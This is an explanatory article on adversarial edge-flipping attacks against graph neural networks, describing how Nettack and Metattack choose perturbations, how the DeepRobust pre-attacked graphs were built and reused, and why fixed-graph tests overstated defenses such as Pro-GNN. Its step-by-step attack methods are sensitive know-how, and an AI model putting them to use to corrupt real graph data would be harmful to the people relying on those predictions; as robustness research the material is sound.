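# Testing graph neural network defenses on fixed, pre-attacked graphs, and why the results misled

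## Graph neural networks, attacks on them and how robustness is measured

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes might be papers that cite one another, people on a social network or proteins that interact in a cell. The model predicts something about each node from the node's own properties (its features) and those of its neighbors. Using the neighbors usually makes the predictions more accurate, but it also lets an attacker change them by adding or deleting a few edges, without altering any node's features. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features.

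Defenses followed quickly. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defenses by type and found that hardly any had been tested by their authors against an attack designed for that defense. The usual test was an attack computed against a different, undefended model. Many authors trained their defense on a few graphs that other researchers had already attacked and released. This fixed-graph protocol took little effort and made papers easy to compare, but its scores poorly predicted how a defense would fare against an attacker who knew how it worked.

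### Node classification on a citation network

Most of this research concerns node classification on a handful of citation networks, of which Cora is the best known. The version that Kipf and Welling (2016) used in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* has 2,708 papers (the nodes) and 5,429 citation links (the edges). Each paper is labeled with one of seven topics and has 1,433 features, one per vocabulary word, which are 1 if the word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. The model gets the labels of 20 papers per topic, about 5% of the total, and has to predict the others. Kipf and Welling measured accuracy on 1,000 test papers.

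The citations help because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, a tendency called homophily. During training, the model has the words and links of all the papers, including the test papers, and lacks only the test papers' labels. This set-up is called transductive learning. Anyone who tampers with the graph before training therefore changes both the training data and the test data.

Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, became the standard undefended baseline. It represents the graph as an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 wherever two papers share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and ignores the direction of citation. One layer computes

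$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, starting with the word features, $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that its own features count too. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, including those self-links. The two $\tilde D$ factors weight node $j$'s contribution to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is a node's number of neighbors plus one. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. The common version stacks two such layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two links away, and turns the final scores into probabilities.

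### One added edge

A toy case with four papers and a two-word vocabulary shows the weakness. Papers 1 and 2 contain only "neuron", and papers 3 and 4 contain only "protein". Paper 1 is linked to paper 2, and paper 3 to paper 4. Suppose the model is a single GCN layer without the function $\sigma$, and training has given "neuron" a weight of 1 and "protein" a weight of −3. A positive score means computer science and a negative score means biology. An attacker adds one edge between papers 1 and 3.

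| Paper | Word | Score from the word alone | GCN score, original graph | GCN score, edge 1–3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neuron | 1 | 1 | −0.26 |
| 2 | neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 3 | protein | −3 | −3 | −1.89 |
| 4 | protein | −3 | −3 | −2.72 |

In the original graph, every node has degree 2, counting its self-link, so paper 1 scores ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. The new edge raises the degrees of papers 1 and 3 to 3. Paper 1 then gets 1/3 from itself, 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 from paper 2 and (1/3)·(−3) = −1 from paper 3, for a total of about −0.26. Its prediction changes to biology even though its text is the same. The other three predictions don't change.

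An attacker can also affect paper 1 without changing its links. With two such layers, adding an edge between papers 2 and 3 would cut paper 1's score from 1 to 0.35, because paper 3's influence reaches paper 1 through paper 2. That drop is too small to flip the prediction in this example. Zügner and colleagues call this kind of indirect attack an influencer attack, as opposed to a direct attack, which changes the target's own links or features.

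The third column of the table stays the same whatever happens to the edges, so a classifier that uses only features is a natural baseline. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network with no access to the graph. It is less accurate than a GCN on clean citation data, but edge attacks cannot affect it. If a defended model falls below this MLP baseline under attack, its user would get better accuracy by ignoring the edges. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) changed 5% of the edges of Citeseer, another citation network, and the GCN trained on the result did worse than a features-only classifier.

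### Budgets, targets and timing

An attacker who could redraw the whole graph would always succeed, so researchers set a budget, $\Delta$, which caps the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. Papers often state the budget as a share of all edges, called the perturbation rate. On Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora with 7,981 edges, a rate of 5% allows about 399 changes. Some papers add further limits. Zügner and colleagues required the distribution of node degrees to stay close to the original, so that the tampering would be hard to notice. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped that rule, partly because earlier experiments had shown that it barely weakens an attack. Attackers can also alter node features, but few of the defenses address that case.

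In a global attack, the attacker tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set with one budget. In a local attack, the attacker tries to get one chosen node misclassified, and the budget is often a percentage of that node's degree. For a node with ten neighbors, a 70% budget allows seven edge flips.

Timing is the other distinction. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before anyone trains the model. Mujkanovic and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

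$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ \ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right).$$

Here $\Phi(A)$ is the set of graphs within $\Delta$ edge flips of the original graph $A$, $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y$ is the labels. The right-hand part is ordinary training on the changed graph $\tilde A$. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the graph that gives the largest loss after that training. Because the training is nested inside the attacker's optimization, in principle every candidate graph needs its own training run.

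Evasion is the simpler case. The attacker changes the graph after training, so the weights are fixed at the values they took on the clean graph:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta}(A, X),\, y\right).$$

The four-paper example was an evasion attack because the weights stayed at 1 and −3. A common shortcut to poisoning is to compute an evasion attack and then train a model on the altered graph. The more direct method is to compute gradients through the training steps.

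An attack can do much more damage through training than through the graph used at prediction. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML with a large budget, 25% of the edges, and then tested different combinations of graph and weights. Weights trained on the clean graph gave 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Weights trained on the poisoned graph gave only 52% on the clean graph, so nearly all the harm came through training. Their attack was designed to spoil training, though, so the small drop with clean weights does not show that evasion is harmless.

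### Seven defenses

Seven defenses appear repeatedly in this literature. Some clean the graph, some change the training, and others change how a node combines information from its neighbors.

- Jaccard-GCN, from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, deletes every edge between nodes with too few features in common and then trains an ordinary GCN.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the graph's broad structure and discards fine detail, where its designers expected adversarial edges to show up.
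- Pro-GNN, from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learns a new graph together with the GCN's weights, and favors graphs that are sparse, low-rank, close to the one supplied and made of links between similar nodes.
- GNNGuard, from Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, compares linked nodes afresh in each layer and down-weights or cuts the edges between dissimilar ones.
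- RGCN represents each node by a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers and gives less weight to the components with high variance.
- GRAND makes several copies of the data with randomly deleted features, spreads the remaining features along the edges and trains an MLP to give consistent predictions across the copies.
- Soft-Median-GDC, from Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaces the weighted average over neighbors with a smooth version of the median, which a few extreme neighbors cannot drag as far.

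### Whose model the attack targets

To solve either optimization problem, the attacker needs a model to use as $f$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three settings by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the trained weights. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model's parameters. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels and can only query the model for outputs.

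Gray-box attackers typically train a substitute on the data they have and attack that. The substitute is the surrogate. Nettack and Metattack, the local and global attacks that defense papers most often borrowed, both use a GCN with the nonlinearity between its two layers removed:

$$f_\theta(A, X) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A^2 X W\right), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}.$$

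Without the nonlinearity the two weight matrices collapse into one, which makes the effect of an edge flip much cheaper to compute. (Geisler and colleagues also use "surrogate" for a loss function that stands in for accuracy, which is an unrelated sense of the word.)

In a transfer attack, the attacker applies the changed graph, without further changes, to a different model. This often works. After Zügner and Günnemann used the linearized surrogate to change 5% of Cora-ML's edges, a standard GCN's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. The error rate of DeepWalk, which represents each node using random walks and no features, rose from 20.3% to 28.1%, but neither model had a defense.

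An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense to target the defended model itself. Jaccard-GCN is a defense that filters edges by the Jaccard similarity of the two papers they connect, which is the number of words the papers share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. Papers 1 and 3 in the toy example share no words, so their similarity is 0. Jaccard-GCN would delete the added edge between them before training, and the transfer attack would have no effect. An attacker who knew about the filter would search only among edges that survive it, such as links to a biology paper that shares some vocabulary with paper 1.

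### Upper and lower bounds

What researchers would like to know is a model's robust accuracy, its accuracy under the worst change that the budget allows:

$$R(\Delta) = \min_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \ \mathrm{accuracy}\left(f_{\theta^*}(\tilde A, X),\, y\right).$$

For poisoning, $\theta^*$ again comes from training on $\tilde A$. Nobody can compute this minimum by brute force, because Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes form about 3.9 million pairs and a 5% budget lets the attacker flip any 399 of them. Actual attacks approximate it by following gradients or by flipping whichever edge looks best at each step.

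An attack therefore tests only one or a few graphs from the set $\Phi(A)$. Robust accuracy is the minimum over the whole set, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on it. If a model still classifies 70% of nodes correctly after an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 70%, and possibly far lower.

How loose the bound is depends on the attack, and choices that seem minor can matter a great deal. Accuracy changes in jumps, so a gradient-based attack has to maximize a smoother loss instead. Geisler and colleagues found that cross-entropy, a common choice, wastes much of a global budget on nodes the model already misclassifies. On large graphs, they often saw the loss rise without accuracy falling. Losses that concentrate on nodes near the decision boundary could double the attack's strength with the same model and budget.

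A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a given prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and provably stable, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the model in the last example has a certified accuracy of 55%, its robust accuracy is between 55% and 70%.

Useful certificates for poisoned edges are very recent. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the edges into several hundred groups, train a separate network on each group and let the networks vote. Each flipped edge falls into one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 500 networks vote for one topic and 300 for the runner-up, no set of 99 flips can overturn the result. But such a fine split leaves almost no edges in each group. On Cora-ML, connectivity nearly vanishes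 beyond about 50 groups, and the separate networks do no better than an MLP, which ignores edges and so needs no certificate against changes to them. Gosch and colleagues beat the MLP baseline by adding predicted edges to each group, but this step still takes too much computation for large, dense graphs. Their guarantee covers only the combined vote, not a single network trained on the full graph.

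## How the pre-attacked graphs were made, released and used

A group at Michigan State University made the pre-attacked graphs by running both Nettack (2018), a local attack, and Metattack (2019), a global one, on four datasets. In 2020 the group put the graphs online, where anyone could load them with a few lines of code. Researchers could then test a new defense against both attacks without running either one.

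### How Nettack picks flips for one node

The attacker first trains the surrogate, a linearized GCN, on the clean graph. The surrogate's weights $W$ then stay the same for the rest of the attack. For a target node $v$, Zügner and colleagues measure progress with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(A; W, v) = \max_{c \neq c_0}\left[\hat A^2 X W\right]_{v,c} - \left[\hat A^2 X W\right]_{v,c_0},$$

where $c_0$ is the node's original topic. This is the score of the strongest rival topic minus the score of the original one. It is negative as long as the surrogate still predicts the original topic, and it turns positive when the prediction changes.

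The search is greedy. In each round, the attacker calculates what the loss would be after each permitted flip and makes the flip that gives the highest loss. The next round starts from the changed graph, and the search stops when the budget runs out. In a direct attack, the permitted flips add or remove the target's own links. A statistical test rules out flips that would shift the distribution of node degrees too far.

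In one round on the four-paper example, the target is paper 1, a computer science paper, and the surrogate has two layers. With only two topics, the loss is paper 1's score with the sign reversed.

| Flip | Paper 1's score afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| Delete 1–2 | 1 | −1 |
| Add 1–3 or 1–4 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Add 2–3 or 2–4 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| Delete 3–4 | 1 | −1 |

Nettack would link paper 1 to one of the biology papers, and a single flip is enough.

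Checking every permitted flip is feasible because the surrogate is linear. The product $XW$ never changes, so the attacker computes it once. Only the target's row of $\hat A^2$ matters, and most of that row is zero because two layers reach only nodes within two links of the target. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry of the row in constant time after a flip, which gives the exact change in the loss. A gradient would only estimate that change, and in their tests the estimate sometimes had the wrong sign.

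For poisoning, Nettack uses the common shortcut of searching for an attack with the old weights, before the model is retrained. This worked very well against undefended models. In the original experiments on Cora-ML, a GCN classified 90% of the target nodes correctly on the clean graph and only 1% after retraining on attacked graphs. Those attacks could change words as well as links, and the budget for each target was its degree plus two.

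Each score depends on the undefended surrogate through both $W$ and $\hat A^2$. The weights $W$ come from ordinary training, and $\hat A^2$ gives every edge the influence it would have in an ordinary GCN, which depends only on node degrees. Jaccard-GCN would delete edge 1–3, but Nettack would still rate adding it as the best flip.

### How Metattack picks flips against a whole graph

Metattack includes the model's retraining in its search for changes to the graph. Zügner and Günnemann treated the graph itself as a hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that engineers normally choose to help training, and chose it to make training go badly.

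The attacker wants to cause errors on the unlabeled nodes but does not know their true labels. In the variant called Meta-Self, the attacker trains the linearized GCN once on the clean graph and uses its predictions as stand-in labels, $\hat y$. The attacker then repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Train a fresh linearized GCN on the current graph, starting from random weights. Zügner and Günnemann used 100 steps of gradient descent.
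2. Measure its loss on the unlabeled nodes, using the stand-in labels.
3. Calculate how that loss would respond to a small change in each entry of the adjacency matrix, including the effect on training.
4. Flip the edge with the highest score, skipping flips that would leave a node with no links or shift the degree distribution too far.

Step 3 is the difficult one. With a learning rate $\alpha$, each training step is

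$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{train}}\left(f_{\theta_t}(A, X),\, y\right).$$

The graph $A$ appears in every step, so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on it as well. The full derivative of the attacker's loss is therefore

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{self}}}{dA} = \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{self}}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{self}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}, \qquad \ell_{\text{self}} = \ell\left(f_{\theta_T}(A, X),\, \hat y\right).$$

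The term $\partial \ell_{\text{self}} / \partial A$ is an edge's effect on the predictions if the weights stay fixed. The product after the plus sign is the edge's effect through the weights, and to compute it the attacker must work backward through all $T$ training steps. Zügner and Günnemann call the total the meta-gradient. Nettack has no equivalent of the product because its weights never change.

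An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot follow the meta-gradient in small steps. Instead, each pair of nodes gets a score

$$S_{uv} = g_{uv}\,(1 - 2a_{uv}),$$

where $g_{uv}$ is the pair's meta-gradient and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the nodes share a link and 0 if they don't. Suppose the meta-gradient is 0.3 for two unlinked papers and −0.4 for two linked ones. Adding the missing link scores 0.3 and deleting the existing link scores 0.4, so the attacker deletes it. The score is only an estimate, since a gradient describes small changes and a flip is a large one. After each flip the attacker trains the surrogate again and recalculates every score.

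This attack relies on the surrogate even more than Nettack does. The surrogate supplies the stand-in labels, and for every flip the attacker trains it from scratch and differentiates through that training. The attack doesn't take any defense into account at any step.

### The released graphs

Jin and colleagues used both attacks to test Pro-GNN, their graph-cleaning defense. The Pro-GNN GitHub repository, which also holds the attacked graphs, dates from 20 May 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In the same month, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) presented *DeepRobust*, a software library from the same university. Earlier libraries for adversarial attacks mostly dealt with images, but DeepRobust also had nine attacks and four defenses for graphs. Its data package gave access to pre-attacked graphs.

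The part of DeepRobust that loads these files is a class called PrePtbDataset, which downloads them from the Pro-GNN repository. It covers four datasets. For each one it offers five Metattack graphs, with perturbation rates of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25%, and five Nettack graphs, with one to five flips per target node. That makes 40 graphs in all. (Another class, PtbDataset, offers only Metattack graphs at the 5% rate.)

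| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Classes | Metattack version | Flips at 5% | Flips at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,485 | 5,069 | 7 | Meta-Self | 253 | 1,267 |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,668 | 6 | Meta-Self | 183 | 917 |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | Meta-Self | 835 | 4,178 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | A-Meta-Self | 2,216 | 11,084 |

Pubmed, like Cora and Citeseer, is a citation network. Polblogs is a network of political blogs with no node features, so Jin and colleagues gave each blog a single feature of its own. To save memory and time on Pubmed, they used A-Meta-Self, an approximation of Meta-Self.

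The flip counts follow the rule in DeepRobust's example code, which multiplies the rate by the number of edges and rounds down. For Cora at 25%, that gives 0.25 × 5,069 = 1,267.25, or 1,267 flips. The attacker can choose them from about 3.1 million pairs of papers. This is a heavy attack because each flip changes the links of two papers, so the average Cora paper, which starts with about four links, has one added or removed. At 5%, there are 253 flips, or about one for every ten papers.

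Cora has 223 fewer papers here than the 2,708 in Kipf and Welling's version because the loader keeps only the largest connected component, the biggest set of papers in which a chain of links joins every paper to every other. For the same 2,110 Citeseer nodes, Zügner and Günnemann list 3,757 edges, while Jin and colleagues list 3,668. When a user asked why the counts differed, the Pro-GNN maintainer did not know.

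Each graph is used with one fixed split of its nodes, with 10% for training, 10% for validation (tuning the model and deciding when to stop training) and 80% for testing. On Cora, that is roughly 250 training papers, 250 validation papers and 2,000 test papers. According to the DeepRobust documentation page *Graph Dataset*, the split is random with seed 15, a number that makes the draw repeatable, so everyone who enters it gets the same split. Users can also download the split as a file with the "prognn" setting, which does not accept Polblogs. The library's source code includes a check that both methods give the same training nodes.

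A Metattack graph should be used with the split for which it was computed, because the attack targets a model trained on particular labels. But the sample code on DeepRobust's reference page for PrePtbDataset loads Cora with neither the seed nor the "prognn" setting, which produces a new random split. A researcher who copied that example would train on labels that the attacker had treated as unknown.

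The released graphs came from the original TensorFlow code for the two attacks. The Pro-GNN repository also has a script for making new Metattack graphs, but it runs DeepRobust's own PyTorch version of the attack. A graph made with that script may therefore differ from the released one, even with seed 15.

### One Nettack graph for many targets

The Nettack files differ more from the original experiments. Zügner and colleagues picked 40 targets per split from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the widest margin, the 10 with the narrowest and 20 at random. DeepRobust includes a script for this selection, described in its *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples*. For the released graphs, however, Jin and colleagues followed the paper that introduced RGCN and targeted test nodes with more than 10 links. On Pubmed, 1,860 nodes qualified, so they sampled 10%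 of them (186) to shorten the attack.

They also took the budget of one to five flips per target from the RGCN paper. This budget is small for such well-connected nodes. A target with 11 links gets at most five flips, while the original rule of degree plus two would allow 13.

The release has a single attacked graph for all the targets at a given number of flips. Nettack attacks one node at a time, so the obvious way to test 186 targets would have been to make 186 attacked graphs and train the defense on each. In *Questions about Netattack*, a discussion thread in the Pro-GNN repository, a user asked how a single Cora file with two flips per node could serve a whole list of targets.

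In an earlier thread, *about the details of the nettack experiment*, Gmrylbx (2021) asked for the code that generated the attack, and the maintainer posted a short loop. The loop runs Nettack on each target in turn, starting from the graph changed by the previous attack, so the final graph contains the flips for every target. This method also comes from the RGCN paper.

As a result, each target is in a graph that also contains the flips aimed at all the others. On Pubmed with five flips per target, the graph contains up to 930 flips, or 2.1% of the edges. A later attack can add to the damage from an earlier one or partly undo it. Nettack also often deletes links. When Gmrylbx ran the loop on 443 Polblogs nodes with one flip each, the final graph had 33 fewer links than the original.

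### From the file to a table of results

A typical experiment on these graphs is short. DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Defense with Examples* gives a complete script for Cora with a 5% Metattack graph, and most of the steps below come from it.

1. Load the clean dataset with the matching split. This supplies the word features, the labels and the lists of training, validation and test nodes.
2. Load the attacked graph. The file contains only an adjacency matrix, plus a list of target nodes if the attack was Nettack.
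3. Train an ordinary GCN on the attacked matrix, with the original features and training labels, and measure its accuracy on the test nodes. This is the undefended baseline. The script also trains a GCN on the clean graph for comparison.
4. Do the same with the defense. In the script, the defenses are Jaccard-GCN, with a similarity threshold of 0.03, and RGCN.
5. For a Nettack graph, replace the list of test nodes with the list of targets, so that accuracy means the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly.
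6. Repeat the training several times, then report the mean accuracy and its standard deviation.

Researchers train the defense on the attacked graph, so the test treats both attacks as poisoning attacks. Jin and colleagues trained each model 10 times at every perturbation rate. They tuned the defenses on the validation nodes, trying six similarity thresholds for Jaccard-GCN and six ranks for the low-rank approximation in SVD-GCN. For Pro-GNN, they used the same settings at every perturbation rate on a given dataset.

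A typical entry in their results is 47.53 ± 1.96, the accuracy in percent of an undefended GCN on Cora at the 25% rate. The 10 runs differ only in their random starting weights and in dropout, a common training technique that switches off a different random selection of the network's units at each step. All 10 use the same 1,267 flips, split, features and labels. The ± 1.96 therefore describes how much the result varies with the randomness of training on this one graph, and a second Metattack run on another split could give a different mean. In their own experiments, Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack separately on five splits and trained each model 10 times per attack.

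The flips are also the same for every defense. A defense that removed all 1,267 of them before training would face no further attack, because nobody computes a new one in response.

In November 2021, a user named Gmrylbx asked whether all the models in the Nettack comparison had used the same data, and suggested using each defense as its own surrogate when testing it, which is close to an adaptive attack. The maintainer replied that he had used a GCN as the surrogate, and that "All (defense) models used the same attacked graphs."

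### Why researchers welcomed the files

The most obvious benefit of reusing pre-attacked graphs was that it saved computation. For a 25% attack on Cora, Metattack trains the surrogate 1,267 times. At 100 steps each, that is 126,700 training steps, and the attacker must also work backward through all of them. Each of the 1,267 meta-gradients has an entry for every position in the adjacency matrix, about 6.2 million numbers. On Pubmed, the matrix has 389 million entries, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes in single precision, and a 25% attack needs 11,084 flips. Zügner and Günnemann estimated that their method could handle graphs of up to roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card, so Pubmed was near the limit.

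Training a defense on a downloaded graph involves none of this. A researcher could fill in a row of results, from 5% to 25%, with five downloads and 50 training runs.

Sharing the files also made results comparable. Metattack starts from random weights in every round, and its result also depends on the data split and the code version. If two groups had each run it themselves, one defense might have looked better only because the attack on it was weaker. With shared files, every defense was tested on the same edge flips, and a new paper could compare its results with published ones.

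Some published results were hard to reproduce even on the shared graphs. songshuhan (2022), another GitHub user, ran Pro-GNN from DeepRobust on the 25% Cora graph and got 51%, far below the published 69.72%. After trying many seeds, songshuhan matched some of the published results, but not the Jaccard-GCN result on Pubmed. The maintainer suggested tuning the similarity threshold.

The files also spread through other software. The *Graph Robustness* tutorial for AutoGL, a graph-learning library from Tsinghua University, uses PrePtbDataset to load a 20% Metattack graph and then tests the GNNGuard defense on it. DeepRobust can also convert its graphs to the format of PyTorch Geometric, one of the most popular libraries for graph neural networks, so researchers could use them with models written for that library. By November 2024, 283 GitHub users had bookmarked the Pro-GNN repository, and 45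 had made their own copies of it.

The people who released the files also encouraged other tests. In the *Pro-GNN* repository, its owner, ChandlerBang, gave the command for generating new Metattack graphs and encouraged researchers to try their models on much larger attacked graphs, for which DeepRobust had since added a more scalable attack. But running that attack requires computing time and a model to target, neither of which is needed to use the 40 files. Mujkanovic and colleagues later collected the graphs from their own attacks on seven defenses and offered them as a minimum test that a robust model should pass before researchers design an adaptive attack against it.

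## What defense papers reported on these graphs

Jin and colleagues made the pre-attacked graphs in 2020 for their Pro-GNN paper, which reported the first scores on them. On Cora with 20% of the edges flipped, the best of the earlier defenses they tested classified 66% of the test papers correctly, and Pro-GNN classified 73%. By 2022, a defense called STABLE had reached 78%. The later papers did not all use the same attacked graphs, so these scores may not show steady progress on a single test. The later papers also left the features-only baseline out of their main comparisons.

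### Pro-GNN and the earlier defenses

Jin and colleagues tested every model on the clean graph and on all five Metattack graphs for each dataset. These are their accuracies on Cora, in percent, averaged over 10 training runs:

| Edges flipped | GCN | RGCN | SVD-GCN | Jaccard-GCN | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 83.1 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
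| 10% | 70.4 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 59.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 69.7 |

Without an attack, the five models are within three percentage points of each other in accuracy. At a 25% perturbation rate, Pro-GNN is 22 points ahead of the undefended GCN. RGCN and SVD-GCN are never more than five points ahead of the GCN, and at 20% both are slightly behind it. Jin and colleagues attributed SVD-GCN's poor results to its being designed to stop attacks on single nodes. Jaccard-GCN did better, but they argued that cleaning the graph once, before training, cannot undo a carefully computed attack.

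The table below shows the results at the 25% rate on all four datasets. The last column is for a GCN that Jin and colleagues trained with every edge removed. It uses only each node's own features, so it works as an MLP baseline on the same split.

| Dataset | GCN | RGCN | SVD-GCN | Jaccard-GCN | Pro-GNN | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 50.5 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
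| Citeseer | 56.9 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.9 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 56.0 | 48.7 | – | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 68.0 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On the three citation networks, none of the earlier defenses reaches the baseline. Someone who used RGCN, SVD-GCN or Jaccard-GCN on these graphs would have done better to throw the citations away. (Polblogs is a special case. With no real features there, the baseline can do little better than guess between two classes, and Jaccard-GCN cannot run at all.)

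The features-only score is the same at every attack rate. On Cora at the 20% rate, RGCN and SVD-GCN are already below the features-only score of 62.1%. On Pubmed, the undefended GCN drops below the features-only score at the 5% rate, with 83.1%, and SVD-GCN is below it even on the clean graph, with 83.4%. Pubmed's features alone predict a paper's topic so well that a defense can score above 80% without gaining anything from the edges.

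Jin and colleagues published the features-only baseline in a separate table, next to GCN and Pro-GNN only, so readers had to combine two tables to see how the other defenses compared with it. They used it to argue that a heavily poisoned graph can be worse than no graph, and that Pro-GNN still extracts something useful from such a graph. The numbers support both points, but Pro-GNN's gains are more modest when measured against this baseline. At 25%, Pro-GNN leads the undefended GCN by 22 points on Cora, 12 on Citeseer and 11 on Pubmed, but it leads the features-only model by about 8, 5 and 3.

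Part of that lead comes from the features too. Pro-GNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ by minimizing

$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top \hat L X) + \gamma\,\ell_{\text{train}}.$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the supplied graph $A$. The next two favor few edges and low rank, and the last is the GCN's ordinary training loss. The term with $\lambda$ uses $\hat L$, a matrix computed from $S$ (its normalized Laplacian), and grows when $S$ links nodes with different features. Jin and colleagues also trained a version with $\lambda = 0$. On Cora at 25%, its accuracy was 56.5%, 13 points lower than the full model's and below the features-only baseline. So on the most heavily attacked Cora graph, Pro-GNN beat the baseline only with the term that compares the words of linked papers. Removing that term lowered accuracy by less than three points on Citeseer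 and barely at all on Pubmed. The Polblogs score in the table comes from the version without it, because that dataset has no node features.

Jin and colleagues reported the Nettack results in charts. Pro-GNN was ahead "in most cases" as the number of flips per target increased. Its lead was clearest on Citeseer with five flips, where it was 23 points ahead of the undefended GCN and 11 points ahead of the other defenses. They also added random edges, up to as many as the original graph had, and Pro-GNN again came first.

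### Later scores and the graphs behind them

Zhang and Zitnik tested GNNGuard by running both attacks themselves instead of using the released graphs, which had come out a month earlier. Their Nettack test was closer to the original design than the released graphs are. It used 40 targets, a budget equal to each target's number of links, and a separate attack and training run for each target. On Cora, an undefended GCN classified 25% of the directly attacked targets correctly. The figure was 21.5% for RGCN, 47.5% for SVD-GCN, 52.5% for Jaccard-GCN, and 70.5% for a GCN with GNNGuard.

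Under Metattack, GNNGuard's accuracy on Cora was 71.4% at the 20% rate and 72.9% at 25%, while the undefended GCN's fell from 57.8% to 53.1%. Zhang and Zitnik concluded that GNNGuard is especially effective under strong attack. GNNGuard's 1.5-point rise may be noise, but the extra flips did it no measurable harm. A less flattering explanation is that Metattack picks flips for the harm they do to an undefended model, so the extra flips made the attack stronger against the GCN but not against GNNGuard.

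Jin, Derr and colleagues (2020) introduced SimP-GCN in *Node Similarity Preserving Graph Convolutional Networks*. The method combines the supplied graph with a second graph that links each node to the 20 nodes with the most similar features. They followed the Pro-GNN paper's attack settings, with rates up to 25%. They did not state whether they loaded that paper's files, but it seems likely because Wei Jin was the first author of both papers. They published the robustness results only as charts, but wrote that SimP-GCN scored more than 20 points above GCN on Cora at the 25% attack rate, roughly matched Pro-GNN there, and ranked first on Citeseer.

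In *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) designed Elastic GNN to make most neighbors' predictions similar but tolerate a few large differences, such as those across an attacker's edges. They wrote that they had generated the attacked graphs with DeepRobust's version of Metattack, but their results for two undefended models, GCN and the graph attention network (GAT), nearly all match those in the Pro-GNN paper. Each paper has 40 scores for these models on clean graphs and at attack rates up to 20%, and 39 of them are the same after rounding. The exception is GCN on Cora at 20%, with 60.0 in one paper and 59.6 in the other. New attacks would almost certainly have produced different scores, so they probably took these rows from the earlier paper and tested Elastic GNN on the released graphs. The two papers share four authors. The Elastic GNN code repository doesn't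 show whether this is what happened, because its robustness example loads a dataset called "Cora-adv", with one split and 10 runs, and the instructions don't explain where the dataset came from.

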